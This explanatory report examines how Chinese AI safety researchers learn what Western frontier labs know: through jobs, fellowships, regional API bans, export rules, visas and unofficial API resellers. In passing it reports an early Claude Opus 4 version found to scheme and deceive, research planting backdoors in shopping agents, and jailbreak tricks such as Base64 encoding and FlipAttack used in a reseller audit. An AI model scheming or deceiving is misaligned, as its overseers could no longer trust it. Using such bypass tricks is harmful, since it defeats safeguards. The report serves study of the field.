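# Chinese AI Safety Researchers: Their Access to What Western Frontier Labs Know, and Their Networks at Home

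## What frontier labs know, how outsiders learn it, and who works on AI safety in China

AI safety research tries to keep AI systems from causing serious harm, whether through misuse or unintended behaviour. Safety researchers test whether a model would help someone build a biological weapon, look for training methods that make models honest, and study loss of control, in which an AI system acts outside human control and people cannot readily regain it. Many work at universities, institutes and small non-profits, but the systems they most want to study come from frontier labs, the companies that train models at or near the highest level of capability. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are Western frontier labs, and DeepSeek and Moonshot AI are Chinese ones.

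China's community of AI safety researchers has grown quickly since 2023. Its members can read the papers that Western labs publish. It is much harder to say how much they can learn about what those labs' staff know but haven't published, because that depends on jobs, travel, personal contacts and trust. In this report, "Chinese researchers" means people who work in mainland China, whatever their citizenship, so a Chinese citizen who works at Anthropic counts as an Anthropic insider.

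### What the labs keep to themselves

Frontier labs publish a good deal of safety research, and with a major release they often issue a system card, a report on the model's abilities, risks and safety tests. Most of the safety knowledge they don't publish falls into four categories.

Results on unreleased models are the most obvious example of what frontier labs know and outsiders don't. Labs test models before releasing them, and they never release some of the models they train. Thorbecke (2026) wrote in *The AI arms race has a new front* that OpenAI and Anthropic face pressure from employees who reportedly worry that internal models are becoming too powerful to launch safely. Almost nobody outside the two companies can check whether those employees are right.

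Labs also know which methods have failed. A team that spends three months on a technique for making models honest, then finds that it stops working on larger models, has little reason to write it up, so outsiders may well spend three months repeating the work. Labs also know the details of how their models were trained. An outsider who catches a model deceiving its user usually cannot tell which data or which stage of training produced the deception, whereas the lab can go back and look. Finally, labs hold records of incidents in which their models did something wrong, either in internal use or in customers' hands. These records contain private data and create legal exposure, so even a lab that favours openness will hesitate to share them.

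Some of this secrecy is reasonable. A full account of how to get round a model's safeguards would help attackers as well as researchers.

While Anthropic was still training Claude Opus 4, it gave an early version to Apollo Research, a London organisation that tests models for deception. Apollo found that this version schemed and deceived so readily that Apollo advised against releasing it, even for use inside Anthropic. The public learned of the finding on 22 May 2025, when Anthropic released a later version and described the finding in its *System Card: Claude Opus 4 & Claude Sonnet 4*. Until then, only Anthropic, Apollo and anyone they chose to tell knew about it. A professor without such contacts would have had to wait for the system card, whether in Beijing or Boston.

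That case ended in publication, but there is some reason to think labs now disclose less than they did. The Foundation Model Transparency Index scores AI developers out of 100 on how much they reveal about their models. The average score fell from 58 to 40, according to Fudan University's *From Technology Race to Multidimensional Game* (2026), a summary of Stanford's yearly AI Index. When labs publish less, outsiders depend more on personal contacts to learn what the labs know.

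Chinese labs publish very little about safety tests. China Economic Review (2026), in *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models*, describes a study by the research firm SemiAnalysis of 857 models that nine leading Chinese companies released between 2021 and mid-September 2026. SemiAnalysis found published safety results for only 31 of the models, and only nine had results at or before launch. It found no safety disclosure at all for 813. The companies may have tested those models privately or not at all. The difference matters for Chinese researchers because a close relationship with a developer gives them safety knowledge only if the developer has some.

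### How knowledge gets out without publication

An informal channel is any route by which unpublished safety knowledge reaches outsiders. Employment probably carries more of it than any other channel. Someone who leaves a lab for a university cannot take documents, but does take a sense of which ideas failed and which results the lab's staff distrust. Fellowships and internships pass on less, but a visiting fellow who spends a few months among the staff or under a staff member's supervision still hears things that don't appear in the resulting paper.

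Visits and private workshops last hours or days, so they are better for discussing questions of judgement, such as which risk a lab takes most seriously this year, than technical detail. Participants often agree that they may use what they hear but not say who said it, which makes these meetings hard to study from outside.

People who read a shared draft see its results weeks or months early and can change the draft. Drafting a technical standard can work in a similar way. In April 2024 the World Digital Technology Academy, a non-governmental body set up under a UN framework, issued two standards for testing the security of generative AI and large language models. *The State of AI Safety in China* (Concordia AI, 2024) reports that people from the American companies Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta and the Chinese companies Baidu, Tencent, iFLYTEK and Ant Group were among those who wrote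 or reviewed them. Ant Group's employees wrote most of the standard on language models. Engineers from rival companies work on the same document in this process, but they can comment on a test procedure without revealing internal results.

Early access to models, which Apollo had, is the narrowest channel. The lab chooses the tester and can set terms on time, tools and what the tester may later publish. But the tester learns something that hasn't been published yet and can still affect the release.

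Knowledge also moves from China to Western labs. Concordia AI briefed Google DeepMind and the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that several frontier labs founded, on its 2023 survey of Chinese safety work. Concordia is a Beijing-based organisation that studies AI safety, evaluates models and connects Chinese and foreign experts. A lot of useful knowledge needs no informal channel because anyone can download it, so showing that Chinese researchers are cut off would require identifying something they could not have downloaded. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* noted that when Shanghai AI Laboratory ran its first broad tests for severe risks in 2025, it used Inspect, evaluation software from Britain's AI Security Institute.

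### The Chinese field

Concordia AI keeps the most useful count of Chinese safety research. It found 57 papers on frontier AI safety in April 2026, up from about 36 in June 2025, according to EconoTimes' *China's AI Safety Output Rises, but Independent Funding Remains Unclear* (2026). The average was just under 15 a month in the roughly six months before May 2024, and six a month in the seven months before that.

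Concordia AI's *The State of AI Safety in China* counts preprints as well as published papers, provided that Chinese authors contributed substantially. The work must concern frontier models, which in practice means large general-purpose models or AI for scientific research. Studies of smaller models do not qualify, even when they are relevant to safety. Concordia AI accepts that it misses relevant work this way, and prefers a dataset whose entries it can be confident about. The exclusion most affects interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, because much of that research uses small models. The count also leaves out research that is only about protecting AI systems from theft or intrusion, such as securing a model's files or the building that houses the computers.

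Concordia AI uses the same dataset to list key research groups. It looks at the last two or three names on each paper, where the senior researchers who guided the work usually appear. The 2024 list included the 11 groups with at least one member in such a position on three or more papers in the dataset. The 2026 list has 28 groups.

These figures deserve some caution because June 2025 and April 2026 are single months, and machine learning output varies with conference deadlines. Comparing 2024 with 2026 also assumes that Concordia AI kept the same rules for counting papers. Still, neither problem could easily explain a rise from under 15 papers a month to 57. The count doesn't measure access to what frontier labs know, since a paper counts the same whether its team worked alone with a downloaded model or had friends at three labs.

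Universities do most of this research and have 20 of the 28 key groups. 80,000 Hours' career guide *China-related AI safety and governance* points newcomers to groups including Peking University's Alignment and Interaction Research Lab, an interpretability group at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, and groups at Tsinghua and Fudan. Professors there sometimes work with companies on safety. By early 2024, for example, Peking University researchers had joined a team from WeChat AI, part of Tencent, to plant backdoors (hidden triggers that make a model misbehave) in AI agents that shop on the web. A Tsinghua group and the start-up RealAI had also tested whether doctored images could fool Google's Bard and OpenAI's GPT-4V. Neither project shows that the researchers saw anything unpublished at an American lab.

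State-backed laboratories are fewer and have more influence with the government. Shanghai AI Laboratory co-authored about one in ten of the papers in Concordia AI's count. IAPS's *Chinese AI Safety Institute Counterparts* describes it as a government-backed institute that exists chiefly to support Chinese industry and produce technical breakthroughs. But in 2025 the laboratory and Concordia AI published a framework for managing severe risks and an analysis of Chinese and foreign models based on it. The laboratory's director, Zhou Bowen, also chairs a group that works on AI safety standards, with vice-chairs from bodies that include a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security, according to Concordia AI's newsletter, AI Safety in China. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a research institute under the industry ministry, works more directly with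 companies. It leads an industry alliance through which 17 developers signed safety commitments in December 2024, and ChinAI, a newsletter of translations from Chinese, reports that CAICT has invited companies to register for its 2026 safety assessments. The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence mostly brings people together. All three belong to CnAISDA, a network China launched in February 2025, which the Carnegie Endowment (2025) calls the country's "self-described counterpart" to foreign AI safety institutes.

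Non-profit groups are the smallest part of China's AI safety field. Concordia AI is the most visible independent organisation, although Kwan Yee Ng, in *AI Policy in China*, calls it a social enterprise. Its monitoring platform tests models from 15 developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek, for risks in cyberattack, biology, chemistry and loss of control, according to its *10 key insights from the frontier AI risk monitoring*. Ng also contributed to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. The writer Nick Corvino, whose essay EconoTimes cites, described independent safety researchers in China as having "basically no money". No published figures test this claim. Chinese donors gave 14.6 billion yuan to scientific research in 2023, but the statistics do not separate out AI safety. Foreign charities cannot easily fill the gap, because they must either register an office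 in China or work through a Chinese partner and send the money through its bank account. China has very few counterparts to Western organisations such as Apollo, which are independent, rely on grants and contracts, and deal directly with labs. Most Chinese safety researchers therefore work in a university, a state institute or a company.

Developers' own safety teams are best placed to know what a Chinese lab knows, but separate safety departments are new. In October 2026 Seed, the AI research unit of TikTok's owner ByteDance, set up a team called Model-Alignment & Preparedness and began a worldwide search for ten researchers, according to AsiaOne's *China's ByteDance sets up AI safety team, launches global hiring drive* (2026). Caixin's *字节跳动单独设立大模型安全部门 把控智能体风险* (2026) reported that the team aims to make AI agents safer and to guard against help with chemical, biological, radiological and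 nuclear weapons. Yicai Global's *ByteDance's Seed to Form New Unit to Tackle Advanced AI Risks* (2026) cites a Chinese press report that no other Chinese frontier lab had such a department. Chinese developers had worked on safety earlier, however. Concordia AI's 2024 list included ByteDance's Responsible AI team, and 80,000 Hours judges that most leading Chinese developers have done at least some safety-relevant research. But when Concordia AI mapped the key groups of 2024 by city, it left ByteDance off because the researchers who had done the relevant work were in the United States.

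### A test of access

Whether these researchers are cut off depends on what "access" means, and it helps to split it into four parts.

Use of models is the easiest to observe. It covers whether a researcher can run experiments on a closed model, which outsiders can reach only through its developer's service or an authorised distributor, and whether the developer ever offers a model before release. Open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and modify, are available both inside and outside China. Contact with people means being able to ask a lab's staff a question and get a candid reply. That contact may lead to sight of unpublished results, though many friendly meetings do not. Influence on what labs do is the hardest to establish. The clearest evidence would be a lab that changed a test, a safeguard or a release date because of what an outsider found.

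The fair comparison for Chinese AI safety researchers is with Western researchers in similar positions outside the frontier labs. A Fudan group can be compared with a group at a comparable American university, and Concordia AI with Apollo. Comparing a Chinese university group with Anthropic's own staff would not show whether working in China limits access, because almost everyone outside the labs lacks what those staff can see. A doctoral student in Leeds, for example, has not read OpenAI's incident records. If equally able researchers in China and the West differ systematically in their access, they belong to different tiers. Otherwise, whether researchers work inside a frontier lab matters more than which country they work in.

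Three hypotheses fit what is known about the field so far. One, the lower-tier hypothesis, is that Chinese researchers belong to the same system as their Western colleagues and share the same questions and many of the same journals, but get less of everything from the labs at its centre. If so, they should trail comparable Western researchers outside the labs on all four parts of the test, most of all on unpublished results, and have nothing in China that makes up for the gap.

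Under the ordinary-outsider hypothesis, the gap mostly disappears when Chinese researchers are compared with typical Western academics, who learn no more from the labs than they do. Chinese researchers may still face extra paperwork and longer journeys. Rules that exclude only people in China would be evidence against this hypothesis, unless they make little practical difference.

The third hypothesis is that Chinese researchers are insiders of a second system, built around Chinese developers. It predicts that they test models for DeepSeek or Tencent before release, move between universities and companies, and see their advice acted on. CAICT's assessments and the joint paper with WeChat AI are early signs of such ties. The small number of published safety tests is harder to interpret. If Chinese labs test thoroughly but don't publish the results, their insiders could know a great deal that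 Western researchers do not. If the labs test little, even a researcher with full access to a Chinese developer could learn less about frontier safety than an outsider can from Anthropic's system cards.

The hypotheses can also be true of different people. A Tsinghua professor who advises a Chinese developer and an unfunded independent researcher in Chengdu may both have no contacts at OpenAI, but only the professor can ask the Chinese developer instead.

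## Using Western models from China: regional bans and unofficial resellers

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google publish rules on where outsiders can run experiments on their closed models, and all three exclude mainland China. Their rules differ on Hong Kong and Chinese-owned companies abroad. For 18 days in June 2026, the US government added its own rule.

### What the three companies forbid

Most experiments on a closed model go through its API, which lets a researcher's program send thousands of requests and store the replies. OpenAI offers its API only in the places it lists, and its online list in June 2026 included Taiwan but not mainland China, Hong Kong or Macau. In 2024, OpenAI announced that from 9 July it would do more to block API traffic from unsupported countries, according to Caixin Global's *OpenAI Enforces Harsher API Restrictions on Unsupported Countries* (2024).

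As of December 2026, OpenAI may block or suspend anyone who uses its services from an unsupported country or offers them there, according to its *ChatGPT and API services in unsupported countries and territories*. It also blocks customers whose payment method comes from an unsupported country. These rules depend on place, not nationality, so an American professor may be unable to log in during a trip to Beijing, while nothing in the rules stops a Tsinghua professor from opening an account during a sabbatical in Boston.

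Google's June 2026 list of places where the Gemini API is available also omits mainland China, Hong Kong and Macau. The restriction is less absolute than OpenAI's, because Google suggests that people in unlisted places try Vertex AI, its cloud platform for businesses. Google announced in March 2026 that it would open Gemini to everyone in Hong Kong, according to Caixin Global's *Google to Open Gemini to All Users in Hong Kong* (2026). The API list still omitted Hong Kong three months later, so the change probably helps people who want to try a few prompts more than those who want to run experiments.

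Anthropic has the strictest rule. It already refused to serve users in China, and on 4 September 2025 it extended the ban to organisations under Chinese control wherever they operate. Under Anthropic's *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025), direct or indirect Chinese ownership of more than 50% is enough for the ban to apply. A safety team in a Chinese company's Singapore office therefore cannot use Claude.

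The same team might have been able to use GPT or Gemini. In July 2026 OpenAI and Google confirmed that they supplied AI to Singapore units of Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI and Google are selling AI to blacklisted Chinese firms*). The sales were legal, although all three parent companies are on a Pentagon list of firms accused of links to China's military. OpenAI said it lets "certain companies" with Chinese owners use its tools in countries where it can apply safeguards and watch for misuse (Il Sole 24 Ore, *OpenAI and Google are supplying AI to Chinese groups*). Google answered critics by pointing to its "strong protections" (Combs, 2026, *Google highlights 'strong protections' amid AI sales to Chinese subsidiaries*). An engineer at a Chinese technology giant could therefore have authorised access to OpenAI's models, while a professor in Beijing who wanted to test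 them for deception had none.

None of the three companies' regional rules makes an exception for universities, non-profit groups or safety research. A company could still grant one privately without outsiders hearing of it, but the public evidence suggests this is unlikely. In February 2026 Anthropic tightened its checks on educational accounts and security research programmes, which were among the routes most often exploited to set up fraudulent accounts, according to its *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026). Access before release seems no more open. Anthropic had outsiders test the safeguards on its Fable 5 model in the weeks before launch, and its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) lists the US government, the UK's AI Security Institute and several unnamed private organisations.

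The ordinary-outsider hypothesis explains access to Western models poorly. A doctoral student in Leeds who has never seen OpenAI's incident records can still open an API account, but a student in Hangzhou cannot because of their location. OpenAI also excludes Russia, Iran and North Korea, but China has far more AI safety researchers than the other three.

### Why the companies keep China out

Anthropic has explained its restrictions most fully. Its first reason, given in 2025, is that companies under the control of an authoritarian state may be legally required to share data or cooperate with intelligence services, and would find this hard to resist wherever they operate and whatever their staff would prefer. Because this argument does not depend on a researcher's intentions, it applies to a sincere alignment researcher at a Chinese state university as much as to an engineer at a military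 supplier, and leaves little room for a safety exception.

The second reason is distillation, the training of one model on the outputs of another. On 23 February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of doing this to Claude. It counted more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, and attributed over 13 million of them to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and over 150,000 to DeepSeek. The exchanges mostly targeted coding, the use of software tools and step-by-step reasoning. DeepSeek's accounts also had Claude grade answers against a rubric, producing the scores needed for reinforcement learning, and write politically safe replies to questions about dissidents and party leaders.

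Anthropic says it traced the accounts through internet addresses, payment patterns and request metadata. It says it linked some of DeepSeek's accounts to particular researchers and matched the metadata on Moonshot's requests to the public profiles of senior staff. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. A company would be taking a large risk by inventing claims this specific, but Anthropic published no logs or account records, so outsiders have to take the attribution on trust.

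None of the three developers had replied when TechInformed published *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation*. Fortune (2026) noted that others have asked where illicit distillation ends and normal industry practice begins. Anthropic calls distillation a legitimate and common way for labs to make smaller versions of their own models. It objects to false accounts, breaches of its terms and copying by competitors.

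In June, Anthropic made a larger accusation, telling the US Congress that it believed Alibaba had used around 25,000 fraudulent accounts to generate more than 28.8 million exchanges with Claude. The same month, OpenAI suspended API access for users affiliated with Alibaba after detecting suspected distillation. Il Sole 24 Ore reported both steps and said Alibaba had not commented on the allegations.

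The companies share some of what they learn about these campaigns. Anthropic passes technical indicators that identify suspicious groups of accounts to other AI labs, cloud providers and the authorities. It also says that unnamed industry partners who had seen the same actors on their own platforms confirmed some of its attributions. OpenAI reported the Alibaba case to the US government. Anthropic found one network that ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed distillation traffic with ordinary customers' requests. Because the companies share information, a network that one of them flags may soon lose access at others, and so may any students whose requests pass through it. Google says its terms forbid distillation, but concedes that regional blocks alone won't stop a sophisticated actor.

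### The Commerce Department's order of June 2026

Until the summer of 2026, Anthropic's own policy kept researchers in China off Claude. On 12 June, the US Commerce Department, which licenses exports of sensitive technology, wrote to Anthropic about two models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Anthropic had held Mythos 5 back from wide release because of its hacking abilities. Fable 5, launched on 9 June, was a public version with added safeguards.

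The order did concern foreign nationals' access. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter required Anthropic to get a licence before providing either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located" (News Times, *Lutnick's Letter to Anthropic Warned of Curbs on Top AI Models*, 2026). The export regulations define a foreign person as anyone who is neither a citizen nor a lawful resident of the United States (Harvard Law Review, *Is Access to Fable an Export?*). Anthropic confirmed the same day that the order covered its own foreign employees. It could not separate foreign users from Americans at short notice, so it switched both models off for everyone.

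The order set its scope by nationality, but Lutnick's stated reason was narrower. Officials feared that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might get the models, according to the Reuters story *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* in the Miami Herald. Concern about hacking and espionage prompted the order, and the immediate trigger was a report that someone had found a way round Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic replied that the technique had exposed only minor flaws that other public models could find too.

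On 26 June the government dropped the licence requirement on Mythos 5 for a list of approved organisations and their foreign employees, and for Anthropic's own foreign staff. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) quotes the letter that made the change. On 30 June Lutnick ended the requirement for both models, according to Cybersecurity News (2026).

The episode changed almost nothing for safety researchers in mainland China, because Anthropic already denied them access. It did threaten foreigners in the West. Had Anthropic been able to apply the order exactly, a Chinese doctoral student on a visa at an American university would have lost access to Fable 5, as would a British or Canadian student, while their American classmates kept it. None of the company rules described above separates users by nationality in this way.

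The order's legal basis matters more for the future. Commerce had long held that using software over the internet, without receiving its code, is not an export. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) cites three advisory opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, in which the department took this position. It also cites a bill in Congress that would grant the power the department now seemed to assume it had. Commerce might answer that giving access amounts to handing over the technology, because users can distill a model's abilities by asking it enough questions. Harvard Law Review finds this unpersuasive. People can also reconstruct source code from a finished program, with difficulty, but the export rules do not treat giving a foreigner the program as giving away the code.

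The withdrawal did not settle whether access counts as an export, as the title of the law firm Spencer Fane's note on it, *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), suggests. At present, OpenAI or Anthropic could decide to admit a Chinese university group to a research programme. If courts or Congress accept that access is an export, the company may also need a government licence, and few companies would apply for one for a handful of academics.

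### What the unofficial resellers supply

Many researchers in China publish experiments on GPT and Gemini despite the regional bans. Some use shadow APIs, unofficial resellers that claim to pass requests to a closed model without disclosing the route they use. These resellers violate both the model companies' terms and Chinese regulations on AI services. The main problem for science is that the buyer cannot see which model is answering.

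*Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) is the first systematic audit of these services. The team, based at CISPA, a German research centre for information security, started with 2,113 papers that had published their code, all from two leading 2024 conferences, ICLR and ACL. In that code it found 92 projects that used language models through an API, and 21 of them (23%) called at least one shadow API. The team then searched GitHub, the main site for sharing code, for other projects that used the same addresses. It found more resellers in those projects and repeated the search until no new ones appeared.

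This produced 17 services and 187 papers. Peer-reviewed conferences or journals had accepted 116 of the papers, and other researchers had cited the 187 nearly 6,000 times. Most of the authors work at institutions in China and other places where the official services are restricted. Price is also a motive, so some users elsewhere could have bought official access but chose a cheaper seller. The 187 papers do not show how common such use is, because the team searched for projects that shared an address. The 21 projects out of 92 are a better indication, but they cover authors from all countries.

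Anonymous individuals ran most of the services, but a laboratory at a prestigious Chinese university ran one. That service's menu marked some models as coming from unknown sources. A student there might well have taken it for an ordinary campus facility.

Between September and December 2025, Zhang and colleagues tested three popular resellers. They bought access to eight models through each and put the same questions to the official versions. The worst result came on MedQA, a set of American medical licensing exam questions. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 83.82% correctly through the official API and about 37% through each of the three resellers. Other models showed much smaller differences on the same test. GPT-5-mini's results through the resellers agreed with the official ones on 92% to 95% of questions.

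The most important tests for safety research involved jailbreaks, which are tricks that get a model to answer harmful requests. The team took 100 harmful requests from JailbreakBench and 50 from AdvBench, both standard collections. It disguised each request in several ways, such as encoding it in Base64 or reversing its letters (FlipAttack). A second model then scored how harmful the replies were.

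| Model and trick | Requests | Official API | Resellers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini, Base64 | JailbreakBench | 0.02 | 0.04 (one service) |
| GPT-5-mini, Base64 | AdvBench | 0.01 | 0.05 (one service) |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, FlipAttack | JailbreakBench | 0.90 | 0.67 to 0.68 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, FlipAttack | AdvBench | 0.95 | about 0.82 |

A rise from 0.02 to 0.04 is small enough that a few odd replies could produce it. But Gemini's score fell sharply at all three resellers, which would lead a researcher to report that Gemini resists this attack better than it does. One possible explanation is that a weakened model struggles to read reversed text and gives a useless reply, which the scoring counts as safe.

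To find out which models were answering, the team used a fingerprinting method called LLMmap, which sends a fixed set of questions and compares the style of the replies with a library of known models. Of the 24 endpoints, 11 (45.83%) failed because their replies looked more like those of a different model than the one advertised. Another three matched the right model poorly. Two of the services sold a model as GPT-5 that resembled GLM-4-9B, a small open-weight model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI. The third sold a model as GPT-4o-mini that resembled Alibaba's small Qwen2.5-7B. A researcher in Shanghai who paid full price for GPT-5 may have been studying a free Chinese model instead.

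A fingerprint match doesn't prove which model a reseller ran, because only the resellers know and a good enough imitation could pass the test. To measure the method's error rate, Zhang and colleagues set up six endpoints, three genuine and three with a substituted model. LLMmap wrongly flagged genuine endpoints 3% of the time and missed substitutions 5% of the time. At a 3% false-alarm rate, 24 genuine endpoints would produce about one false alarm, but the audit found 11 failures. The real error rate may be higher, since the team built its trial around the kinds of substitution it already suspected, but it would have to be many times higher to account for the 11 failures.

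Model substitution does not explain Gemini 2.5 Flash's collapse on medical questions, because the model passed the fingerprint test at all three services. The team suspects that the resellers ran the real model with its reasoning switched off or cut short to save money. Checking only the model's identity would not have revealed this. Price did not predict how far a service's accuracy fell.

The audit covered only three of the 17 services over four months. Resellers often change their suppliers, and four of the 17 services have since closed. Results also differed among the three services tested. Four of the 24 endpoints showed no warning sign on any of the audit's measures, and three of those four were at the same service. The team did not rerun any of the 187 studies, so it has not shown that any particular paper is wrong. It did show that readers can't tell which papers are sound, and that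 the authors often can't either.

A reseller can distort a safety result by secretly substituting another model. In a hypothetical case, a team in China tests how often a jailbreak works on a Western model, "Model W", by sending 200 harmful requests through a reseller. The reseller passes 120 of them to a cheap model, on which the jailbreak works 70% of the time, and the other 80 to Model W, on which it works 7.5% of the time. The team counts 90 successes, 84 from the cheap model and 6 from Model W, but has no way to separate them, so it reports a 45% success rate against Model W instead of the true 7.5%.

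The team then adds a defence to its prompts and runs the 200 requests again. By now the reseller has changed suppliers and sends every request to the real Model W, which complies with 15 of them. The team concludes that its defence cut the failure rate from 45% to 7.5%, although the defence had no effect. A Western group with official access would try the defence, fail to reproduce the result, and perhaps think less of the next paper from the same university.

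Shadow APIs therefore don't make up for the lack of official access. They are good enough for drafting an email or fixing code, where the user can see whether the output works, but a safety measurement is reliable only if the researcher knows which model was measured. The problem also affects studies of other models, because researchers now use closed models as research tools. The CISPA team, for example, used GPT-4o-mini to score the harmful replies it collected. A group in China that did the same through a reseller could get unreliable scores even for a Chinese model running on its own computers.

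### Western researchers and Chinese open-weight models

Western researchers face no comparable obstacle in studying leading Chinese models, because many Chinese developers release their models' weights. The CISPA audit used two such models. To check its fingerprinting, the team ran GLM-4-9B behind one of its own test endpoints under the name GPT-5. It also gave the same exam questions to Qwen2.5-7B and to GPT-4o-mini, the model Qwen appeared to have replaced. Qwen came close to the official GPT-4o-mini on graduate-level science questions (42.93% against 44.61%) but did much worse on competition mathematics (3.33% against 14.44%), so a single test may not reveal a substitution.

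Researchers can do more with a model's weights than with any API account. They can examine the model's internals, retrain it to see how easily its safeguards can be removed, and keep the exact version so that a colleague can repeat the work five years later. The developer cannot withdraw the model or cut off their access, and need not know about the study.

Researchers in China have less access to Western models than Western researchers have to Chinese ones, but they do have some. They can use Western open-weight models such as Google's Gemma and Meta's Llama. They can also download the same Chinese models that Western researchers can, and Chinese institutions run their own safety tests on them. Interpretability research needs a model's weights, and neither a professor at Stanford nor one at Fudan has access to those of GPT or Claude, so the two are close to equal in that field.

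The disadvantage mostly affects research on how closed Western models behave. A group in China has no official way to test whether the safeguards described in a system card work, or to repeat a Western study of deception in the newest Claude. A Western lab is also most likely to act on studies like these, because they concern a product it sells. The lower-tier hypothesis fits this part of the evidence reasonably well.

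A limited exception for safety research would probably carry little distillation risk. Running the audit's jailbreak tests on one endpoint takes roughly 1,800 exchanges (150 requests, each tried with four tricks, three times per trick). The smallest distillation campaign Anthropic described was more than 80 times as large. The test requests would be repetitive, which is one of the signs of distillation Anthropic looks for, but a company that knew who was sending them could cap the number. A cap would not address Anthropic's legal argument about state control.

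Zhang and colleagues ask the companies to consider sponsored access for researchers. They also suggest a simpler option, having a co-author in a supported country run the official queries. This requires less from the companies, but it helps only researchers in China who already have a willing colleague abroad.

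## Crossing the border: American visas, Chinese travel limits and researchers who change sides

A researcher in China can find colleagues abroad by going to work alongside them for a few months. This requires an offer, a visa, the right to do the work, and permission to leave China. Western programmes and consulates decide the first three, but a Chinese employer or ministry may decide the last, so a researcher with a place in Berkeley can still be unable to go.

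### From an offer to a desk in Berkeley

MATS, an American non-profit that runs research fellowships in AI safety, is probably the most realistic route. Its next programme lasts 12 weeks from 19 January 2027. It advertises mentors from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, a stipend of $6,400 a month, and free housing and travel. Fellows meet their mentor for at least an hour a week, according to MATS's *Frequently asked questions*, and spend much of the rest of their time among other people in the field. Over the programme, a fellow could spend a dozen hours with a lab employee, enough time to learn which published results that person doesn't believe.

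MATS accepts applicants of any nationality and provides J-1 visas, the American visa for exchange visitors. A doctoral student at Peking University who applied by the deadline of 6 September 2026 and received an offer in mid-November would have about nine weeks to get her visa. First, a sponsor approved by the State Department has to issue her a certificate called Form DS-2019. MIT's *Frequently Asked Questions about J-1 Procedures* describes how a university does this for visiting scholars. She then pays a government fee and attends an interview at a US consulate. SLMath, a mathematics institute in Berkeley, listed the fee as $220 in its *Information on Exchange Visitor J-1 Visa* (2023). The consulate can hold her application for extra security checks, which have no fixed deadline.

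If she doesn't get the visa, MATS can probably give her a place in its London office, but as a Chinese citizen she would also need a visa for Britain, and MATS offers no visa support there. MATS allows remote participation case by case, depending mostly on the mentor. It gives technical fellows up to $16,000 a month for computing, but if she worked from Beijing, she could not officially spend any of it on Claude or GPT because of the regional bans on closed models.

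The Anthropic Fellows Program pays more, $3,850 a week for four months, but is harder to enter from abroad. Fellows must already have the right to work in the United States, Britain or Canada and must stay in that country during the programme, even if they work remotely. Anthropic says it cannot currently sponsor visas. Applicants in Beijing without the right to work in one of these countries are excluded, as are those in São Paulo or Berlin. A Chinese citizen on a British graduate visa qualifies on the same terms as a British student in Leeds. This evidence fits the ordinary-outsider hypothesis well, because the rule favours residents of three countries over everyone else.

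In OpenAI's pilot Safety Fellowship, which runs from September 2026 to February 2027, outside researchers work with OpenAI mentors. According to *Safety Fellowship*, a listing on an effective altruism website, fellows receive API credits and can work in Berkeley or remotely, but they get no access to internal systems. Any unpublished knowledge that fellows pick up, whichever country they are from, will therefore come from talking to their mentors.

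GovAI, an AI governance research group, can sponsor three-month work visas for its London fellowship, according to its *UK Winter Fellowship 2027, Research Track*. But its Washington programme took only people who already had the right to work in the United States, according to *DC Summer Fellowship 2026*.

A permanent job needs a different visa, usually an H-1B for skilled workers or an O-1 for people of extraordinary ability. In September 2025 President Trump imposed a $100,000 fee, initially set to last one year, on new H-1B petitions for workers outside the United States. A frontier lab can pay that for someone it badly wants, but a safety non-profit with eight employees probably can't.

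### American restrictions on Chinese applicants

Proclamation 10043, which Trump signed in May 2020 and President Biden left in place, also bars some Chinese citizens from entering the US on student or exchange visas, including the J-1, for graduate study or research. It covers anyone with past or present ties to an organisation that supports China's "military-civil fusion" strategy, the policy of putting civilian technology to military use. Those ties include studying or working at the organisation, doing research for it or receiving its funding. The proclamation exempts fields that the State Department considers irrelevant to the strategy, but AI is unlikely to be one of them.

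The government has not published a list of the organisations. Applicants generally expect trouble if they attended one of the "Seven Sons of National Defence", universities with close military links that include Beihang University and Harbin Institute of Technology. A Beihang graduate who wants to stop AI agents from deceiving their users could therefore be refused a visa because of a degree finished years earlier.

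The State Department counted nearly 2,000 refusals under the proclamation in the 2021 fiscal year, a small number compared with the tens of thousands of student visas it issued to Chinese citizens. The count excludes people who didn't apply because of the rule. The department publishes refusal rates by nationality for visitor visas but not for J-1s, so outsiders cannot work out how often Chinese AI researchers are refused one.

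The proclamation may now apply to some MATS fellows it would not have affected a year earlier. For the winter 2026 programme, MATS told foreigners in an older version of its *Frequently Asked Questions* to apply for B-1 business visas, or to use the visa waiver if their country had one. It has since switched to J-1 sponsored exchange visas, which the proclamation covers, unlike B-1s. The switch is an improvement for most foreign fellows, but for a Beihang graduate it could mean an automatic refusal instead of a consular officer's judgement.

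American policy became harder to predict in 2025. In late May the State Department stopped scheduling new interviews for student and exchange visas, then resumed about three weeks later with wider checks on applicants' social media. Secretary of State Marco Rubio also announced a drive to revoke the visas of Chinese students, including those with Communist Party connections or in critical fields, yet in August Trump said that 600,000 Chinese students would be welcome. By December the administration had begun revoking visas of Chinese students with ties to their government, according to KrASIA's *Chinese AI researchers in US torn between promise, politics*. A Chinese doctoral student in Texas told KrASIA that people with O-1 visas should be safe, but that nobody could be sure what Trump would do.

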